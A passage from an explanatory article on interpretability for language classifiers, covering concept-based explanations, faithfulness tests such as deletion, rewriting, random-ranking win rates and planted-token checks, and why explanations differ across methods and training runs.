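Across all seven models, removing a ClassifSAE concept changed 10% to 18% of predictions on average. When the prediction did not change, the remaining concepts presumably supported the same class. Removing a concept is more precise than subtracting a whole cluster average, because it leaves the rest of the rebuilt vector unchanged.

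HI-Concept had a larger effect on six of the seven models, as expected, because its training rewards concepts for affecting the prediction. But its concepts were active in 39% to 62% of texts, compared with 8% to 10% for ClassifSAE, and the texts that shared a concept were less similar in meaning. Removing a feature that means little more than "positive review" will change many predictions, but the feature will not explain why "unpredictable" counted as positive. A concept with a smaller effect and a clearer meaning may be more useful for explaining that.

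Le Bail and colleagues note that few methods connect concepts to both the input and the output. ClassifSAE's concepts describe whole texts, so the experiment supports a link between concepts and predictions but does not establish how individual words are tied to concepts.

### Passing scores from features back to words

One way to fill this gap is to compute how each input affects each feature. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, do this for ModernBERT, a recent model of the BERT type that they trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from text generated from patients' records. They place a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and use the chain rule:

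Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂xₖ

Here ψᵢ is the importance of feature i to the prediction, ∂aᵢ/∂xₖ is how strongly input xₖ affects that feature's activity, and Φₖ is the input's final score.

The separate terms of this sum link words to concepts, which the other methods fail to do. Suppose that "unpredictable" strongly activates a "surprise" feature that favours a positive prediction, contributing 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It also weakly activates a "fault" feature that opposes it, contributing −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12. Displaying both terms would show that the model treated the word partly as praise and partly as a complaint. The framework instead adds them to get 0.18, so the reader sees only an ordinary heat-map.

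The framework then combines the results of six attribution methods. It trains another network to produce scores that resemble their weighted average, concentrate on a few tokens, and change little when the input changes slightly. On the two-class task, the instability measure was about 5.6 for a gradient-based method and between 1.0 and 1.6 for the full framework. Because the training objective included this measure, the improvement mainly shows that the training worked. Adding the autoencoder to IG and similar gradient methods left their instability at about 5.6.

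Mamalakis and colleagues also gave the top-scored half of the tokens to ChatGPT-5.1, which found clearer clinical patterns in the versions that used the autoencoder. This again tests plausibility. They did not delete the top-scored words to see whether the diagnosis changed, or switch off features to see whether the words lost their effect.

The study gives an example of why the sense of a word matters. One of the sources its framework marked as informative was the FAQ, which in these records is the Functional Activities Questionnaire, a test of how well people manage everyday tasks. The same three letters were a top keyword for online discussion in the lists by Rönnqvist and colleagues, so a list organised by spelling would put the two senses together.

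### Models with built-in concepts

All the methods so far look for concepts in a model trained without them. Guide Labs instead trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to pass much of its computation through named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents and condensed them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to mark these concepts in over a trillion tokens of training text.

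The model has a concept module between its main layers and its output layer. In simplified form, the module writes the final vector h as a sum:

h = Σ꜀ a꜀ · e꜀ + r

Here a꜀ is the activity of concept c, e꜀ is its direction, and r is everything that the named concepts do not cover. The logit for an output token y is the product of h with that token's weights W_y, so it splits into parts as well:

logit(y) = Σ꜀ a꜀ · (e꜀ · W_y) + r · W_y

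This split is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder's rebuilt vector differs slightly from the original, and the explanation misses whatever was lost. Steerling-8B is designed so that the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output, and a user can strengthen or suppress one by changing a꜀.

Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens, so it has learned to represent a position that contains no information. This gives attribution methods a more natural baseline than a vector of zeros.

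Adding concepts reduced performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. Madsen and colleagues also tested models of different sizes and found that the loss did not grow with model size. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the part that the concepts did not cover.

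Even when the sum is exact, a concept may not match its name. The names come from the annotator, and the model could learn to activate "praise" for anything that tends to occur in favourable reviews. The remainder r can also carry information about a word that no named concept captures. And the annotator labels whole passages, not the individual words that express a concept. Steerling-8B can attribute its output to input tokens as well as to concepts, but to show that "unpredictable" acted through "praise", a user would still need to remove the word, check that the activity of "praise" falls, and then restore that activity to see whether the original output returns.

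## How can one test whether a score is faithful?

Removing a word and running the model again is also the usual way to test attribution scores. If a method ranks "unpredictable" first, removing that word should change the output more than removing a lower-ranked one. It is hard to know what such a change proves, however, because the shortened input is a text that nobody wrote.

### Deleting and keeping the top words

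A deletion test removes words from the text, highest score first, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty text and adds the words in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that most later work uses:

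comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Here p is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text x, and r is the set of top-scored words. High comprehensiveness is good because removing those words lowered p a lot. Low sufficiency is good because those words alone gave nearly the same p as the full text. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words raised p.

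Both numbers depend on how many words r contains, so researchers often average over several cut-offs. The result for comprehensiveness is called the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/(K + 1)) × Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without rₖ)], for k = 0 to K

The set r₀ is empty, and each later set contains more of the top-scored words. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) remove one word at a time until none are left. Scores from papers that use different cut-offs are not comparable.

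In an invented example, a classifier gives "A wonderfully unpredictable plot" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An attribution method ranks the words in the order "unpredictable", "wonderfully", "plot", "a".

| Top words | Probability without them | Fall | Probability with only them | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| unpredictable | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
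| … and wonderfully | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| … and plot | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| … and a | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.25 | | 0.15 |

The averaged comprehensiveness is 0.25 and the averaged sufficiency is 0.15. The same probabilities give the reverse ranking, which puts "a" first and "unpredictable" last, a comprehensiveness of 0.15 and a sufficiency of 0.25. Even this ranking gets a positive comprehensiveness, because the probability has to fall at some point as the text disappears. A score therefore means little without the score of a random ranking on the same model and texts.

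DeYoung and colleagues used random scores as a control. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 with LIME, 0.142 with gradients, 0.129 with attention and 0.058 with random scores. Of the three methods, attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness.

Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the full-text probability from the probability with only the top words, so a higher score is better. In the example, "unpredictable" on its own has a sufficiency of 0.30 under the original definition and −0.30 under the reversed one. Anyone comparing tables from two papers needs to check which version each uses.

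### What deletion does to the text

The main objection to deletion tests is that a change in the model's output could come from the missing word or from the damage to the sentence. For example, deleting "unpredictable" from "The steering is unpredictable" leaves "The steering is", a kind of fragment that a classifier trained on whole reviews has rarely encountered in training.

Hsia and colleagues showed how much the scores can depend on a model's behaviour on fragments. They built a program that combines a BERT classifier with a second BERT model, which classifies each input as a whole text, only the top-scored words, or a text without those words. The program sends whole texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations for them stay the same. It sets the probability of the predicted class to 0 when the top-scored words are missing and to 1 when the input contains only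 those words.

On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.18 to 0.89. Random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME got without the trick. The experiment shows that a comprehensiveness score can change greatly while the model's treatment of real texts stays the same. It does not show that published scores are inflated, because no ordinary classifier uses this trick.

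Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural the altered texts are for a model. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a left-to-right model with about 2 billion parameters. One was fine-tuned to classify texts and the other was a general instruction-following model. They counted a text as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences.

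For the instruction-following version, deleting the top-scored words from film-review sentences produced unnatural text in 20% to 81% of cases, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the words with a mask token or an "unknown word" token did so in over 93% of cases. For the fine-tuned version, the figure never exceeded 2.3%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to such changes. This is only partly reassuring, because a classifier that is less sensitive to unnatural text can still misclassify it.

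One remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Hsia and colleagues object that this produces a different model from the one whose predictions needed explaining. Other researchers keep the model unchanged and train a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts, then use it to score the highlighted words. But a highlighting method can encode the label in its choice of what to highlight, for example by marking a full stop in every positive text and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues reached optimal scores with two such encodings.

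Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful with respect to a particular set of interventions only if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Their Steerling-8B meets the second condition for masking because it was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens. A fine-tuned BERT classifier meets it only in part, because its pretraining included mask tokens but its fine-tuning normally did not.

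### Rewriting the text instead

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose changing the top-scored words instead of removing them. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the text so that it stays fluent but should get a different label. The test has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the editor on texts in which 5% to 50% of the tokens are masked, so that it learns to fill the gaps in a way that suits a given label.
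2. Mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method scores highest.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text suits the class the predictor ranked second.
4. If the prediction does not change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The method that needs the least masking counts as the most faithful. The editors' texts were unnatural for the instruction-following version of Gemma in only 1% to 11% of cases. Three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods for both versions of Gemma, but the rankings from deletion and masking agreed poorly for the instruction-following version.

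The table shows the average share of tokens masked for film-review sentences with the smallest editor. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Method | Fine-tuned Gemma-2b | Instruction-following Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Occlusion | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
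| Random ranking | 44.6% | 44.8% |

The gradient norm scores each token by the length of its gradient vector, so the score has no sign. Gradient norm and occlusion clearly beat the random ranking on the fine-tuned model, but their advantage shrank on the instruction-following model, where no method consistently beat random on news topics. Integrated Gradients (IG) did no better than chance on these sentences, although Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, far fewer than usual.

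Testing a score with fluent rewrites shows where new words can change the label, but those may not be the words that produced the original prediction. For example, an editor can turn "an unpredictable plot" into a complaint by changing "unpredictable" to "tedious" or "plot" to "mess". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the predictor.

### Random rankings and the way words are removed

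Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep deletion but build the random control into the score. Their test keeps the top-scored 20% of tokens, alters the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [s(altered text) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

One test keeps only the words with the highest attribution scores and measures how much of the model's score for its prediction remains, relative to an empty text. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The test then keeps 50 random sets of the same number of tokens and counts how many have lower retention than the top-scored words. If 46 do, the win rate is 92%. A ranking unrelated to the model's behaviour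 should have a win rate of about 50%.

Basu and Chakraborty either delete the unwanted tokens or replace them with tokens drawn from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that would give away a class. They call the replacement "retrieval infill". In the example it produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which keeps the original length but is hardly more natural than the version with tokens deleted. For the same two highlighted words, retention drops to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

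They ran both versions on four English classification tasks and seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives three results for attention scores.

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference between two sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference between two sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

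Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. Switching between deletion and infill as the way to remove tokens changed whether attention passed this threshold in 5 of 28 cases, and shifted its win rate by up to 44 percentage points. Deletion usually produced higher win rates on short texts, while infill usually did on long reviews, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

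The method of removal matters even more for models that never learned a mask token. In a small test of GPT-2 on film-review sentences, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% when an "unknown word" token replaced the other words. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to degenerate outputs. The same scores could look fairly good or much worse than chance in a paper that reported only one of these numbers.

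They recommend reporting at least two ways of removing tokens and treating any difference between the results as uncertainty. Agreement, as with Qwen 2.5, is stronger evidence than either result alone, but it is not conclusive because both methods leave a few highlighted words without their original context. For example, a test that keeps "unpredictable" in "unpredictable steering" but replaces "steering" removes the word that determined the adjective's meaning.

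In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%. Most of these involved gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", but some are indistinguishable from chance, such as DeepSeek's 49.4% for attention on news topics. Others are plainly worse than random, such as GPT-2's gradient scores, which won only 29.5% of comparisons on inference between two sentences.

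The random control also changed conclusions about much larger models. Basu and Chakraborty applied it to the written reasoning of ten frontier models, removing whole steps instead of words. In 53 of 120 comparisons, the win rate and the ordinary comprehensiveness score disagreed, and in 49 of those only the ordinary score was favorable. For Llama-70B on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. Removing almost any step did great damage, so the high score was not evidence that the chosen steps were especially important.

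A single explanation is harder to judge than an average. For BERT on film-review sentences, 11.4% of LIME's explanations were significantly better than random, but none of those from IG, attention or gradients were. Part of this difference comes from the statistical test. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the study's correction for testing 500 texts, at least 50 must reach this minimum before any counts as significant, so a method with only 40 excellent explanations would be reported as having no significant ones.

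### Faithfulness and agreement with people

Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with human judgement. In the sentence-inference dataset, people had marked the words that justified each label. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the researchers measured how much the top-scored tokens overlapped with those words, then correlated the overlap with the win rate. All three correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value, so explanations closer to the human ones were no more faithful by this test.

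With about 400 examples per model, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weak relationship remains possible. It also covers only one task, the one where the choice between deletion and infill made the largest difference. Still, the result supports the distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew on conceptual grounds. A developer who picks an attribution method because its highlights match human ones has no evidence from this test that the method is faithful.

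### Comparing methods at equal amounts of text

Deletion tests use only the ranking of the words by score. "Soft" tests also use the size of the scores, treating a score between 0 and 1 as the probability of keeping a token. For each token, the test either keeps the input vector or sets it to zero, and it averages the effect over many random draws. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that soft tests favour methods that give high scores to everything, because high scores keep more of the text.

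On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while integrated gradients (IG) kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 for soft sufficiency and IG got 0.089, where higher is better. The random scores contained no information about the model and beat IG only because they left more text in place.

Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average equals a fixed value π:

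(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 have an average of 0.47. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, with an average of about 0.33. At π = 0.33, every method keeps a third of the tokens on average, and the order of the scores does not change. The two measures are then

π-Soft-NS = max(0, D(zero) − D(kept)) / D(zero)

π-Soft-NC = D(removed) / D(zero)

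D is the distance between the model's next-token predictions for the original text and the altered text. The "zero" text has every vector set to zero, the "kept" text tends to retain the high-scoring tokens, and the "removed" text tends to lose them. π-Soft-NS is the version of sufficiency and π-Soft-NC is the version of comprehensiveness, and higher scores are better for both. Huang and Chan compute them for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under each curve.

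After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as one would hope. But on comprehensiveness, at least two real methods scored below random on average for each model. For Llama on film-review sentences, most methods beat random on sufficiency only when π was between about 0.5 and 0.65. Huang and Chan cannot say whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

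Grad-ELLM, the paper's own attribution method, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but not the best sufficiency. The averages deserve some caution because comprehensiveness can exceed 1. For one model, it reached 2.4 on a set of yes/no questions but stayed below 1 on the four other datasets, so that one dataset dominates the average. The correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but zeroed vectors are still no more natural than deleted words.

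### Optimising the test score directly

Zhou and Shah searched directly for the word ranking with the best test score, rather than inventing an attribution method and then testing it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how the words are ranked, but a 19-word sentence has more than 10¹⁷ possible rankings. They therefore used beam search, which builds the ranking from the top down. At each step, it extends each of the 100 best partial rankings with each remaining word in turn and keeps the 100 best results.

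They compared the rankings on film-review sentences with a RoBERTa classifier, searching for the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
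| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search merely finds odd sequences of deletions that happen to disrupt the model's predictions. The rankings also did well on most other measures and in tests with known answers. Zhou and Shah recommend using the search itself as an attribution method.

Comparisons between methods can favor those whose scores are computed in much the same way as the test. LIME learns its scores by hiding many combinations of words, so it has an advantage in a test that also hides combinations of words. Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat occlusion in a test that removes only the top word and checks whether the prediction flips, because occlusion scores are defined by that same removal. Occlusion's success in this test is therefore not independent evidence that its scores are faithful,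 and it can win while still giving redundant words scores near zero.

### Planting words with a known role

A planted test avoids these problems by making the right answer known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, to rely on artificial tokens. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens first. Their procedure works as follows:

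1. Take a real dataset and add about 20% more examples, made by inserting new tokens into copies of real texts and setting the label by a rule.
2. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data alone.
3. Test both on new texts whose labels follow the rule. The first model should be almost perfect, and the second should do no better than chance.
4. Compute attributions for the first model and count how many of the planted tokens appear at the top.

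The third step makes the test convincing. The BERT models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the new texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50%. Only the planted tokens could have indicated the correct labels, so they must have determined the predictions of the models trained on mixed data. The attribution methods then explain predictions on complete texts like those the model saw in training, although some methods, such as LIME, still alter the texts to compute their scores.

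In the simplest version, one token decides the label on its own. In the "token in context" version, an indicator token sets the label to 0 or 1 only if a third token, the context token, is also in the text. Without the context token, the indicator has no effect on the label. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single planted tokens into ordinary training texts without changing their labels, so that the model had to learn the combination. Leaving out the rest of the text, the rule amounts to

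f = context · indicator₁ − context · indicator₀

The planted rule has the same form as the invented function for "unpredictable", with the context token in place of the adjective and the two indicators in place of "plot" and "steering". It therefore acts as an artificial ambiguous word, with the advantage that the experimenters know the model learned it.

The table shows what share of the two relevant tokens ranked in the top two. The three numbers are for short film-review sentences, long film reviews and comments labelled for toxicity.

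| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 |
| LIME with 3,000 copies | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 |
| IG from a mask or "unknown word" baseline | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 |

The gradient norm found both tokens almost every time for BERT, but typically only one of them for the LSTM. On the toxicity comments, a reader would have to go 26 places down the LSTM's ranking on average to see both. Finding only one of the two tokens, a score of 0.5, is a serious failure when a word is ambiguous, because highlighting "unpredictable" without "steering" omits the part that explains the prediction.

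LIME found a single planted token in BERT at least 98% of the time, and gradient times input always found it in the LSTM, but both did much worse with a combination of tokens. A developer who tests methods only on single words could therefore choose one that fails when a word's effect depends on context.

The comparison in the table favors the gradient norm over the other methods because the norm has no sign. Bastings and colleagues ranked tokens with signed scores by how strongly they supported the prediction, so a method that gave a planted token a large score with the wrong sign would have ranked it near the bottom.

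This probably also explains why the gradient norm came first here but last among the real methods in Zhou and Shah's deletion test. Because the norm has no sign, it can give the highest ranks to words that opposed the prediction, and deleting those words makes the model more confident. A test that checks only where the important words are does not penalise this. The gradient norm also did well in the editor test, which is similar in this respect.

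### Planted clues in longer prompts

More recent planted tests use larger models and whole prompts. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of solved examples followed by a question. All but one of the examples fitted two rules. For instance, "aa → aaaa" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters", but "vvv → vvvvv" can only mean "add two letters". A faithful method should give the unambiguous example one of the two highest scores, because the model needs it and any one of the others to identify the rule.

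The study tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the tasks, and excluded questions that a model got wrong. Occlusion, which hid one example at a time, generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the simple norm usually came first and IG last. Ye and colleagues suggest that IG's path suits prompts poorly because the points between an empty prompt and the real one may not represent the same task. The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models.

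Even occlusion often missed the decisive example, for a reason that also applies to ambiguous words. With Gemma-2-2B, it ranked the example among the top two in 93% of cases on the letter-adding task but only 58% on a task about choosing a letter from a sequence. Without the decisive example, the model defaulted to one rule on the second task, getting 98% of the questions right when that rule was correct and 0.5% when the other one was. Hiding the example therefore changed almost nothing in about half of the questions, because the default was already right.

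A sentiment classifier could treat "unpredictable" in the same way. If it uses the film-review sense unless something contradicts it, hiding "steering" would change the prediction, but hiding "plot" would not. Occlusion would correctly show that "plot" made no difference, but a reader might wrongly conclude from this that the classifier ignores context.

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for IG. It finds that IG scores reliably capture the influence of individual examples in a prompt, and that later examples generally score higher, a pattern also found with gradient-free methods. The two studies can both be right if IG tracks broad patterns of influence but struggles to single out one decisive example. For an ambiguous word, singling out the decisive clue is the harder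 and more relevant task. Agreement with other methods is also weaker evidence than a test with a planted answer, because several methods can share an error.

The position of text in the prompt also complicates these tests. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses five models of up to 7 billion parameters and prompts in which the source of the answer is known. Different attribution methods favoured different positions in the prompt. Part of this could reflect how the models use long texts, since the biases were strongest in the Pythia models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that part could come from the methods, whose results depend on the baseline input and on removals that make the text unnatural. Moving the passage that contains the answer and checking whether the model still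 uses it would help separate these two causes.

The 2026 tests of FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, which hid facts in long documents, extend the approach to models that reason before they answer. These tests measure faithfulness only where the model could not have answered without the hidden facts. Without a check like the one Bastings and colleagues made in their third step, a method could get a lower score for correctly showing that the model had ignored those facts.

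## Why do methods, training runs and small rewordings give different explanations?

A developer who explains the same prediction twice can get two different heat-maps if the second comes from another attribution method, a copy of the classifier trained with another random seed, or a text with one word replaced by a synonym. What the difference means depends on which of these changed. Two methods applied to one model may measure different quantities. Two training runs produce two models, which may actually rely on different words. A reworded text is a new input, and the model may process it differently even if the prediction stays the same.

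### Differences between methods

Some disagreement arises because methods define a word's importance differently. For "unpredictable plot", occlusion gave each word +2 and integrated gradients (IG) gave each word +1, and both were correct for the same function. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices such as the baseline input and how a method removes words. In their view, which of two methods is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low correlation indicates an error only if the methods are meant to compute the same quantity.

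How much methods appear to disagree also depends on how agreement is measured. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) shows heat-maps for a film-review sentence in which almost every method except IG highlighted "technically". The heat-maps look alike, but the average Kendall correlation between them was 0.01. Kendall's measure compares the order of every pair of words and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a 20-word sentence, only 19 of the 190 pairs include the top word, so two methods that agree on that word and order the rest independently would have an expected correlation of 0.1. A low value can therefore come mainly from words that no reader would notice.

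Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for systematic differences by training classifiers on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third put different punctuation marks in random order. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and the more recent ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences per dataset, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level.

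They then applied six methods to 1,000 test sequences and recorded which token got the highest score. The methods were LIME, a variant of SHAP called Partition SHAP, plain gradients, IG, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. Without any bias, the top score should fall equally often on every position and every type of token. Three measures describe the departures from this, all using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

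- Bias-cons is the average distance between the distributions from two seeds, so a low value means that the seed makes little difference.
- Bias-agg is the distance between the distribution pooled over all ten seeds and a uniform one. It mixes the model's bias with the method's.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method's pooled distribution and those of the other five methods on the same model. It is meant to isolate the method's contribution.

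Kamp and colleagues computed each measure once for positions (position bias) and once for types of token (lexical bias). The table shows Bias-agg, averaged over the six methods.

| Dataset | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Lexical bias, BERT | Lexical bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
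| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT had the lower position bias in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset and method, and BERT had the lower lexical bias in 15. Across seeds, position bias was also more consistent in ModernBERT, and lexical bias was more consistent in BERT. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, but two models are too few to establish a general one, especially since these two differ in size, pretraining data and position encoding. The result does show that a newer model doesn't always give less biased explanations.

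Plain gradients stood out for their position bias, which reached 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where the top score very often fell on the first token. On the same data, IG spread its top scores more evenly across positions but gave them to full stops more often than to commas.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal any of this. On the punctuation marks, removing the top-scored token changed the probability of the correct label by at most 0.01 on average, and keeping only that token changed it by at most 0.07. A classifier at chance level has no real prediction that removing tokens could weaken, so these measures cannot distinguish a biased method from an unbiased one.

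The six methods gave different distributions of top scores across positions for the same classifiers, so the classifiers cannot be the only cause of the unevenness. They may be part of the cause, because a classifier trained on random labels may still respond more to some positions than to others, and an uneven distribution would then be correct.

Kamp and colleagues also tested the models on a task they could learn, recognising whether English text expresses a causal relation. Both models did this almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each input joined three sentences that were either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six orders of each triple, so each sentence came first, second and last equally often. If the same sentence drives the prediction in every order, the top-scored token should fall equally often in the first, second and last sentence of the input.

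The biases were mostly smaller here. In BERT, the top token was in the last sentence slightly too often, especially for non-causal texts, which have no causal word to highlight. ModernBERT was more even overall, but on causal texts its bias ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP. With LIME on BERT, the top tokens were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", while with IG on ModernBERT they also included punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate".

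On causal texts, the most biased method was IG for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT, and plain gradients were no longer the outlier. A developer therefore cannot measure a method's bias on one task and subtract it on another.

### Differences between training runs

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) introduced two tests that later work often cites. The different-initialisations test compares two copies of a classifier trained on the same data, but with different random starting values for the layers on top of the pretrained encoder. The untrained-model test compares a trained classifier with a copy whose top layers have random weights. The study used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on financial headlines, two sets of film reviews and short biographies.

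For texts on which both models made the same prediction, the study compared the quarter of tokens scored highest for each model. It measured their overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both top quarters divided by the number in at least one of them. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Two training runs | Trained model and random top layers |
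|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

IG's similarity of 56% means that roughly 72% of the top tokens from one run were also top tokens in the other. Two random selections would have a similarity of about 14%, so retraining changed the explanations noticeably but did not make them arbitrary.

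The two trained models in the study only had to predict the same label. One could call a review positive because of "unpredictable" and the other because of "gripping", and faithful explanations would then have to differ. The study nevertheless describes the models as functionally equivalent and treats the differences between their explanations as a failure of the methods.

The untrained-model test gave the more worrying result, because only SHAP clearly distinguished the trained classifier from the randomised one. However, the randomisation did not change the encoder, which contains most of the weights. The gradient norm may mainly reflect how strongly each token affects the encoder's output, regardless of what the top layers do with it. This is a good reason not to read a gradient-norm heat-map as a list of the words the classifier learned to associate with a class.

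All the methods also beat random scores in a deletion test on the randomised classifier. A faithful method should pass that test, because the output of a classifier with random top layers still depends on the words. The study counts the result as another failure, but it is better understood as a warning that a good result in a deletion test is no evidence that the model has learned its task.

Other work from the same year found less instability. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that random initialisation had a limited effect on the scores, though the effect was larger in longer sentences. *More Than Words* (2021) repeated the two tests, scoring whole sentences instead of tokens. With SHAP and BERT on film reviews, two training runs had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. However, an exact match is easier with sentences because a review has far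 fewer sentences than tokens.

More recent results show when the training run matters. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per task from RoBERTa or its French counterpart CamemBERT. They computed attribution scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. They kept only models with similar accuracy and texts on which those models all made the same prediction, then correlated each model's scores with the average scores of the others.

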